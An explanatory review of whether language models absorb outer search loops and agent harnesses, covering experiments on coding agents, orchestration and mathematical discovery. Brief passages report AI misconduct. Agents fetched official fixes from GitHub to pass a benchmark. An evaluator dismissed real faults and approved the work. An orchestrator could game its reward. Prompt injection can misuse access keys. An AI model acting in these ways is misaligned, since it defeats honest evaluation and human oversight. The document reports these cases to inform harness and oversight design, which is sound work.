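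Qu's account fits most of the evidence, though the experiment used artificial tasks and models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning is good at absorbing a loop that samples repeatedly and keeps what works. It can go further when the model has the component skills and sometimes combines them, or when someone supplies examples. The disagreement already affects spending. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long training run because its trained model solved 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while the base model solved 20. The team noted that it had not tried the longer, more varied training for which other researchers report real gains.

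Reinforcement learning may also absorb some parts of search more easily than others. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, training made the models' written searches wider but barely deeper. The models proposed better moves and chose better among them, but struggled to find lines longer than five moves. On the hardest puzzles, training also strengthened their existing preference for some of the wrong moves.

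### Training a model on a loop's transcripts

Gai and colleagues tested the imitation route by putting a model inside a loop, recording what the loop did, and training a second model, the student, on the transcripts. The student then had to work without the loop. It could write out the whole transcript, including the dead ends, instead of searching silently.

Most of their experiments used tiny Transformers with two layers and about 680,000 weights, on two tasks. One was to produce strings of 64 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. They tested each student on familiar problems and on a less familiar mix, such as Sokoban puzzles with longer solutions.

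One loop used backtracking. The model proposed a step, and a verifier estimated how likely the model was to finish correctly from there. If a step cut that chance from 80% to 20%, the loop undid it with 75% probability. The other loop used A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. It kept a list of positions to explore and always took the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and the box's distance from the target. It then added to the list the positions reached by the two moves the model rated most likely.

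The A* loop solved 99% of familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of less familiar ones. Student models of the same size as the model in the loop solved far fewer than their teachers. Those trained only on transcripts did worse than the original model did without a loop. When Gai and colleagues instead further trained the original model on a mixture of transcripts and ordinary solutions, its performance stayed about the same.

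More data did not close the gap. Twenty times as many transcripts barely changed the result, and neither did longer training, other transcript formats or transcripts from less familiar puzzles. Three other changes helped:

- **A larger student.** Gai and colleagues tried students with 100,000 to 11.5 million weights. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking loop. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 but never closed.
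- **A simpler loop.** In this version, a verifier flagged a wrong bracket, and the loop deleted the last four and let the model try again. On familiar strings, the student reached about 97%, compared with 94.7% for the original model and 99.6% for the loop with a perfect verifier. On less familiar strings, the best students reached only 68%, compared with 65% and 87.3%.
- **Longer reasoning.** A model learned to write out some of the steps in a calculation with 20 operations. Without a loop, its accuracy jumped when it learned to write 19 steps instead of 18, and from then on it matched the loop.

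The last result is less impressive than it sounds because the model caught up only when it wrote down nearly the whole calculation, and the loop it matched had a verifier that already had every correct step. Still, the result suggests that a model can take over a long procedure if it has room to write the procedure out.

### The same test on competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. The loop arranged its calls to the model in a tree. The model wrote many independent solutions, then read them in small groups and wrote a new solution from each group, repeating this step until one solution was left.

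The model alone solved about 31% of the problems, while the loop solved 43.6% with 85 calls. The best students of the same size levelled off near 36%, so they kept less than half of the gain. They came close to their teachers when the tree was small, but only the teachers kept improving as it grew. On trees with three rounds of merging, the students' performance collapsed.

Training more of the student's weights added only 2.2 points, while replacing the 1.7-billion-weight student with a 4-billion-weight one raised the score above the teacher's. But Gai and colleagues appear to have made that comparison with a four-call loop, not the 85-call loop that scored 43.6%. The larger model was also presumably better at mathematics to begin with, so its success does not show how much it learned from the transcripts.

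Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to current systems. The researchers switched off Qwen's extended reasoning, the ability that reinforcement learning had developed most in models like R1. They also trained the students only by imitation. A student rewarded for correct answers might have found a shorter method of its own, as the string-rewriting model did, instead of reproducing every step of the loop.

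### What absorbing the loop would save

A student that answers in a single call sounds far cheaper than a loop that makes 85. But these students write out the transcript, so one call can contain as much text as all of the loop's calls together. The following table counts the cost of one solution by the 1.7-billion-weight model as 1, and assumes that all solutions are equally long and that the cost of each token is proportional to the model's size:

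| System | Solutions written | Relative cost of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model alone | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7B model in the 4-call loop | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B student writing out the 4-call transcript | 4 | 4 |
| 4B student writing out the 4-call transcript | 4 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B model in the 85-call loop | 85 | 85 |

By this estimate, the larger student costs more than twice as much to run as the small loop it replaces. The loop's final call also has to read the three earlier solutions, which narrows the difference but does not remove it. The student's cost would fall to about 2.4 if it could skip the failed attempts and write only the final solution, but it would then no longer be carrying out the loop's search in text.

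The student that scored 36% was cheaper to run than the 85-call loop. Students failed on the deepest trees, so this one must have imitated a loop of at most 21 calls, and so written at most about a quarter as much as the 85-call loop. It was also less accurate, so whether it saves money overall depends on the cost of a wrong answer.

The loop is also faster. An operator can run the 64 initial solutions of the largest tree at the same time, then the 16 that merge them, then the 4 that merge those, then the final one, so the loop takes about as long as writing four solutions. A student has to write all 85 one after another, which takes about 21 times as long.

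For a stronger model, the transcript may not fit. Gai and colleagues also examined QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights that writes proofs for olympiad problems. Its developers report that a loop raises its score on one benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues put the model in their own tree-shaped loop. Trees with five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results. A tree with 40 calls did, but its transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can take in at once. They did not try to train a student on it.

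### Why one pass cannot follow every path

Gai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot absorb some loops however much it is trained. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer at once, it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, whatever the size of the problem. A loop can call the model repeatedly and so carry out a sequence of steps of any length.

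Their example is determining whether one can drive from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. The model in the loop only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one given place to another. The loop keeps a list of the places reached so far, uses the look-ups to find new places directly reachable from those, adds them to the list, and stops when there are no more. For a map of 1,000 places, this takes at most a million look-ups. The student sees the whole map and has to determine at once whether a route exists.

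The proof compares three classes of problem:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with simple AND, OR and NOT gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Looking up one street is in this class.
- **TC⁰** allows the same circuits to use gates that take a majority vote. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything a fixed-depth Transformer can compute in one pass is in this class.
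- **NL** contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess its next step and always guesses well. The route problem is one of the hardest in this class, because a TC⁰ solution to it would yield one for every other problem in NL.

The theorem assumes that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, the route problem lies outside TC⁰, so no fixed-depth Transformer can solve it in one pass for maps of every size.

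A very short passage of reasoning does not take the student beyond TC⁰. The theorem still applies when the number of symbols the student writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds just a few symbols. There are then so few possible passages that a circuit could check them all in parallel, adding only two layers to its depth.

### Where the theorem stops

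The theorem is about maps of unlimited size. A particular model may handle every map up to some size, and the proof does not estimate that size. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given model could absorb a given loop on the problems that customers bring.

The theorem also does not explain why the students failed in the experiments, because they wrote long transcripts, which it does not cover. It holds even if the student has far more weights than the model in the loop, as long as the student's depth stays fixed, but in the experiments larger students did better. Those larger students also had more layers, but a five-by-five puzzle is a small, fixed problem that a big enough network could solve in one pass. The failures may have had more to do with how hard it is for a small model to learn a long transcript without mistakes.

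The theorem applies to loops in which each step depends on the one before. The 100 patches in the first section's calendar script are independent, so the theorem does not rule out training a model to absorb that kind of loop, and the pass@k results suggest that reinforcement learning partly does this. A model can also learn to do some procedures in a single pass that people write out step by step. Gai and colleagues cite a proof that a model can learn to tell whether a few chosen digits in a string contain an odd number of ones, first by writing out the steps and then with fewer and fewer of them. A network can do that count in parallel, so it does not need a long chain.

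The theorem does not apply to a model that can write out as much reasoning as it needs. Such a model can list the places it has reached, look up the next streets and continue, as the loop does. Sampling more short answers is not always a substitute. Gai and colleagues cite a result that one long chain of reasoning can solve a route problem on two-way streets that a majority vote over many short chains cannot, though this result also rests on an unproved conjecture.

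A developer who removes a step-by-step search loop may therefore find that the model does the same search in its written reasoning, unless the network can take additional steps without writing them. Each answer would still need the computation that the loop used to trigger.

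## Software agents: better models against better harnesses

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read, edit and run a software project's code. A company that sells one can improve the harness now or wait for a better model, and developers disagree about how much of the harness will still be needed as models improve.

McAteer (2026), an engineer who builds agents, argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that "models keep absorbing the harness into their weights" and that engineers then delete those parts of the harness. One reason is that developers now do reinforcement learning inside harnesses. McAteer cites OpenAI, which trained its codex-1 model on real coding tasks in various environments. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working across several context windows by compaction, replacing earlier text with a summary.

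In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani rejects the advice to wait for the next model, arguing that a better harness can bring out capability that the original harness left unused. In Osmani's example, a team changed only the harness of its coding agent, and the agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang expects the distinction between model and harness to fade, because the most powerful language models will be scaffolds in which a neural network can call itself recursively.

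A better model affects some parts of the harness differently from others, which these predictions don't account for.

### What a harness contains

Researchers often use mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, as a baseline. It gives the model a task, runs each shell command the model writes, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. If the text outgrows the context window, the attempt ends. Liu and Han (2026) explain in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, a long system prompt (instructions sent with every request) and automatic compaction of the text. Commercial harnesses also ask for permission before some actions and can run the agent's code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach.

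In all of this, the model proposes one action at a time and the harness carries it out, so none of it is search in the strict sense. METR's Triframe harness does search. Before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The harness then executes only the highest-rated action. METR's other harness, ReAct, is a plain loop. Preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct.

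Comparisons between commercial harnesses therefore mostly measure differences in prompts, tools and memory. They give little evidence on whether it is worth generating several solutions and choosing one.

### Which parts a better model replaces

Context resets are the clearest example of a harness component that a new model made unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers therefore made the harness periodically clear the window and restart the model with notes on the work so far. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so they removed the resets.

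In other cases the memory code stays, but the model decides what to remember. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models that used the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction it could use, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Anthropic says its models have become better at choosing what to remember, although the later ones may also have been better at web research.

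The code that manages a model's memory still matters a great deal when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared a harness that kept the full conversation with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the second harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two did about equally well on two of three benchmarks.

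Models have taken over only part of the planning that harnesses used to do. Anthropic's harness for building whole applications had a planner, which expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator, which wrote the program, and an evaluator, which tested it. The generator built one feature at a time, in "sprints". Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for finishing the feature, 27 of them in one case. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer in charge removed the sprints, and the new model worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because the model built less ambitious applications without it.

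Removing the sprints also removed the written agreements. The model still has to divide up the job, but a supervisor no longer gets a list of criteria for each stage.

Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Many of the deleted lines were rules that had prevented older models' mistakes, such as writing too many comments. Newer models could judge how to handle such things from the surrounding code, and the rules sometimes conflicted with what users wanted. But the Claude Code team said in an interview that older models still receive the full prompt (Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). A company that also runs cheaper models therefore can't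 delete its old instructions entirely.

The evaluator is the part of Anthropic's harness closest to a scorer. With Opus 4.5, it found serious faults throughout a build. With Opus 4.6, it was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the generator had learned to handle reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because in early tests it would identify a real fault, then dismiss it and approve the work.

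A model needs some program to run its commands, so tools can't disappear entirely, but the model can take over the work of combining them. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output instead of reading all of it, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

Permissions and sandboxes differ from other parts of the harness because their purpose is to restrict the model. McAteer, who expects models to absorb most of the harness, makes an exception for them: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* suggests why these parts matter more as models improve. An attacker may hide instructions in text the model reads and cause it to misuse a password or access key. Limiting the key's powers assumes that the model can't do much with what remains, which becomes less likely as models improve. Anthropic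 therefore keeps the keys where the model's code cannot reach them.

Liu and Han needed a similar barrier to get valid results. The agents in their early tests had internet access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

Models are starting to make some permission decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second copy of Claude reads each shell command and judges whether it is safe. Anthropic recommends auto mode only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, and says separate tools with fixed checks may still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions.

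### Changing the model or changing the harness

In February 2026, METR compared two product-grade harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with its own simple ones, ReAct and Triframe, and found no statistically significant difference in how long a task the models could complete. To check whether differences might be due to chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two harnesses were equally good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

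The test somewhat disadvantaged the commercial products. They are designed mainly for people who check in on the agent's work, but METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more, and no one was there to reply. METR also tested GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had trained for Codex, but doubted that the Codex version would have more than doubled the length of task completed.

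Liu and Han addressed the problem of chance more directly by running the same model in the same harness twice. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models solved, averaged over repeated runs where there were any:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
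|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

Replacing the weakest model with the strongest raised the number of tasks solved by more than 20. Changing the harness made a difference of at most six or seven tasks, and no harness was best for every model. Repeated runs of the same model in the same harness differed by up to three tasks. On the 445 easier tasks, which allow more precise comparisons, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 percentage points across four models.

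In a typical comparison, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. This suggests that the extra effort would be better used to run one harness twice and select the better patch. If two runs solve the same number of tasks but differ on 13%, each solves about 6.5% that the other misses. An outer loop that ran the same harness twice and always recognised a correct patch would therefore gain about 6.5 points over a single run, more than most of the harness differences that Liu and Han measured, though scorers that reliable are rare.

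Other recent tests also found little benefit from elaborate harnesses. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), which has agents work on software that runs AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests in the same project. With each of the four models compared, mini-SWE-agent completed at least as many chains as each of three richer harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke existing features more often when it had more tools.

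Results over time show a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Meanwhile, the difference between harnesses narrowed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Opus 4.5, OpenHands, a much more elaborate open-source harness than mini-SWE-agent, scored only 0.8 points higher, at 77.6%, and Anthropic's own harness scored 80.9%.

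These SWE-bench Verified figures come from different sources, with different reasoning settings and numbers of retries, so they exaggerate or hide some differences. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorised a fix needs little help from its harness, so memorisation could explain part of the narrowing.

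*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) includes an experiment that directly compares improving the harness with training the model. AI research agents tried to improve a weak coding system that scored 32.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In one run, an agent that could edit only the harness raised the score to 38.0%. In another, Kimi K3 could change the training data, the training program and the harness, and it raised the score to 51.7% without changing the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, editing the harness alone left the score at 8.9%, while changing both training and harness raised it to 22.4%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a weak model may need more training before a better harness can help it much.

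### Harder tasks and weaker models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that harnesses can matter more as models improve. GAIA is a set of practical questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Before the experiment, Starace registered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The experiment compared ReAct with two more structured harnesses. In one, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed progress. In the other, the model wrote a complete plan before it acted.

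The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for Claude models on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the harness with a planner and rater. These figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault, which mostly hit Claude models in the structured harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the gap.

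Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that the pattern depends on the kind of software work. They tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair bugs in existing projects, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The trend was less smooth for the DeepSeek models, but the strongest scored almost the same in both harnesses, 34.3% and 33.7%.

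On ProgramBench, an agent writes a large program from scratch to match an existing one that it can run. The OpenCode harness consistently helped only the newest models. A complicated harness is useful only if the model can follow its procedures, and apparently only the strong models could. The task was also hard enough to leave them room for improvement.

Hu and colleagues then added one part at a time to mini-SWE-agent and measured how the ProgramBench score changed:

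| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helpers with specific jobs | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The specialised helpers studied the original program's behaviour, compared the new program with it and reviewed the work before submission. Helpers with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores. Compression cut input tokens by more than half but discarded details that the model needed later. With all the parts together, Qwen3.7-Max scored 50.25 points, about two points below Claude Code.

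Better checking changed how the agent worked as well as its score. When Qwen3.7-Max copied jq, a data-processing program, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran 133 experiments on the original, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran 43 experiments, and its copy passed 68%.

Both studies switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the planners, raters and reviewers may have supplied planning and checking that the models could have done in their own reasoning. Neither study shows how much of the gain would remain with extended reasoning switched on.

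Harness effects appear larger on leaderboards than in most of the controlled tests. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with results from at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst results was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in another harness. But teams submit their own results, use different prompts and budgets, and may have tuned their harnesses to this test. A better model could also raise the score by more than any of these gaps. In Codex, the score rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

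For very small models, the harness can determine whether the agent produces anything at all. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models with 0.75 billion to 4.7 billion weights in five harnesses. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent left none of the requested files, and 85 of those runs ended as if nothing had gone wrong. Their own harness gave the best results, but with the smallest model, much of its advantage depended on one rule that stopped the model from repeating itself. Removing that rule lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that their data could not settle whether a harness helps more or less as models grow.

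A harness can also take over much of the reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, using 5% of the questions from four tests about what people in a story believe or want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to a suitable procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one test, the questions followed such regular patterns that rules could answer them.

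In this experiment, a strong model's understanding of a task ends up in code that people can read and a weaker model can use, which is the reverse of internalisation. This works where a task has enough structure to turn into rules. Repairing an unfamiliar program usually involves much less of that structure, and the experiment did not test software work.

The evidence fits Anthropic's account of its evaluator better than it fits either camp's general prediction. A harness adds most when a task is somewhat too hard for the model alone but the model can do it with help. A better model needs less help with that task and can do harder ones with help. The Anthropic engineer who removed the sprints concluded that the space of useful harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

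### What the extra software costs

Harnesses with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

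Liu and Han found smaller cost differences, ranging from under 10% for some models to a factor of three or four for another. They traced these differences to the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, the amount of old text the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A harness that sends little text at each step can still cost the most if it leads the model to take many more steps.

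More development does not necessarily solve this. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model. Token use nearly doubled, but the success rate did not improve overall.

A company that pays for those tokens has good reason to delete instructions and procedures that no longer help, but less reason to delete an outer loop that finds more correct answers. Anthropic's first three-part harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent when both built a program for making video games. The harness produced a game that people could play, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls, which made the cheaper run worthless to a customer who wanted a working program.

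### A model that directs its own helpers

Training can also keep a loop in place but give the model control of it. In an ordinary outer loop, a programmer decides how many copies of the model to run, what each should do and how to combine their results. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to make these decisions itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented commercial example of this approach.

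The main model, or orchestrator, can choose to create a helper, much as a coding agent can choose to run a test. The harness starts the helper and returns its report. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the orchestrator according to how well the whole job went. The orchestrator could learn to start helpers that contribute nothing, so Moonshot used a measure called Critical Steps, which rewards progress made in parallel and penalises work that only appears parallel. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 helpers through 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can direct 300 through 4,000.

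Using more helpers does not always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of helpers, Kimi K2.5 had the most helpers running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Helpers can duplicate one another's work or wait for results, so the orchestrator also has to divide the task well.

A swarm may be dividing up work rather than searching, as when 20 helpers each read a different document. If they each attempt the same repair and the orchestrator keeps the best patch, the swarm is searching, but the criterion for "best" may now be in the orchestrator's weights instead of a line of code.

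The harness still carries all messages between the orchestrator and its helpers, so it can record them, and a programmer can still limit or stop the helpers. But the harness's code no longer contains the plan. A supervisor who wants to know why the orchestrator divided the job as it did, or preferred one helper's patch to another's, has to rely on the orchestrator's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

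## Mathematics and discovery, where answers can be checked

Outer loops should do better in mathematics than almost anywhere else, because a short program can check many kinds of answer exactly and a single proof can justify an enormous search. If better-trained models don't need outer loops even here, the loops have weaker prospects in fields where answers are harder to check.

### An evolutionary loop, step by step

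AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, looks for programs that produce record-breaking mathematical objects. One of its problems is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. People write a starting program and a scorer, which checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square and then adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve repeats four steps:

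1. Choose. The loop takes a program from a store of earlier programs, with a few others as inspiration. It favours high scores but also keeps some variety.
2. Edit. A language model reads these programs and proposes changes to the chosen one.
3. Score. The loop runs the edited program, which outputs a list of positions and radii, and the scorer computes the total.
4. Store. The loop saves promising new programs with their scores, so that later rounds can build on them.

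The model's weights never change, so all the progress accumulates in the store. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, explains that systems of this kind often divide the store into "islands", populations of programs that evolve separately. From time to time, the loop clears the worst islands and restarts them from programs that did well elsewhere. Otherwise, the descendants of one early success could crowd out every other approach.

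The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with coins. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. According to Smith, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 problems and set a new record on about 20%.

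These searches can be cheap relative to what they find. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, generated 2 million programs to obtain one result, which cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

### How much the evolution adds

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether a loop needs all this machinery. In their plain sampling method, they ask a model for many programs independently and keep the best. In their sequential method, they ask for a batch, show the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, ask for another batch, and repeat. The selection does not favour high-scoring programs.

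AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they ran both methods against ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 to spend on each problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. The table shows four of the nine problems:

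| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

At this budget, elaborate rules for selecting programs added little. But plain sampling is still an outer loop, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find these results in a single attempt. Simple methods also seem to have limits, since neither simple method came near AlphaEvolve's 593 on the kissing number problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it's unclear how much of that gap came from evolution. Individual comparisons with ShinkaEvolve are uncertain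 because it ran only once on each problem.

How people posed a problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. On the same $20 budget, every method they ran lowered the bound to 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. None of these systems rewrites its own problem in this way.

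Improvements that come from hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for the effect of a better search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice such as putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. All three runs with that prompt reached the result its developers had published, but only one of three did when most of the advice was removed.

A loop is much less useful when its scorer is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues also had search methods design harnesses for AIME problems, scoring each candidate on only three rounds of testing. The searches tended to pick harnesses that had scored well by luck. On new problems, all of these harnesses did worse than a simple hand-written one that chose among several answers by voting.

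Smith reached similar conclusions by building an elaborate loop and then taking it apart. An agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write a program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When the agent got stuck, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. Across 132 proteins, the resulting program averaged 0.842 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, averaged 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

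Smith then preregistered a plan and compared ten versions of the loop with independent sampling from the same model. Seven of the ten did not beat independent sampling. The full loop scored lower than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. On separate test data, the best program from any loop scored within 0.002 of the best independent sample.

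One task in biology is too little evidence for Smith's inference that agents can't reason their way past what training put in their weights, and that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". The task does support the narrower finding of Gideoni and colleagues that a good scorer and many attempts can produce most of the result with little added procedure. A loop of attempts and scoring is also easy to build, so any company with access to the same model can have one.

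### Refinement loops on the ARC puzzles

A better model can also overtake an expensive search loop within months. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, each with a few example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It can test candidate programs on the examples without a separate scorer, though a program can fit them all and still have the wrong rule.

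The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said the main theme of progress in 2025 was refinement loops, which repeatedly test and revise a candidate solution. The company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The foundation found that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

In February 2026, less than three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Poetiq's loop, for about $1 a puzzle. The new model still wrote long passages of reasoning, so it may have been proposing and testing rules in them. It may also have been trained on similar puzzles. The foundation had already noticed another Gemini model using the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning when the prompt didn't mention it.

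### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each. Over three years, AI systems reached high scores on it, but they used search in quite different places.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, using a search run by code outside the model. People first translated the problems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof, trained by a method based on AlphaZero's, then searched through possible proof steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the problem and trained on them during the attempt, so some of what it found by searching went into its weights before it finished. It solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved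 a fourth, for a combined 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean. Much of the search had therefore moved into the models' written reasoning. Google said its system, Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of thought in parallel and combined them, so some search may have remained outside that reasoning.

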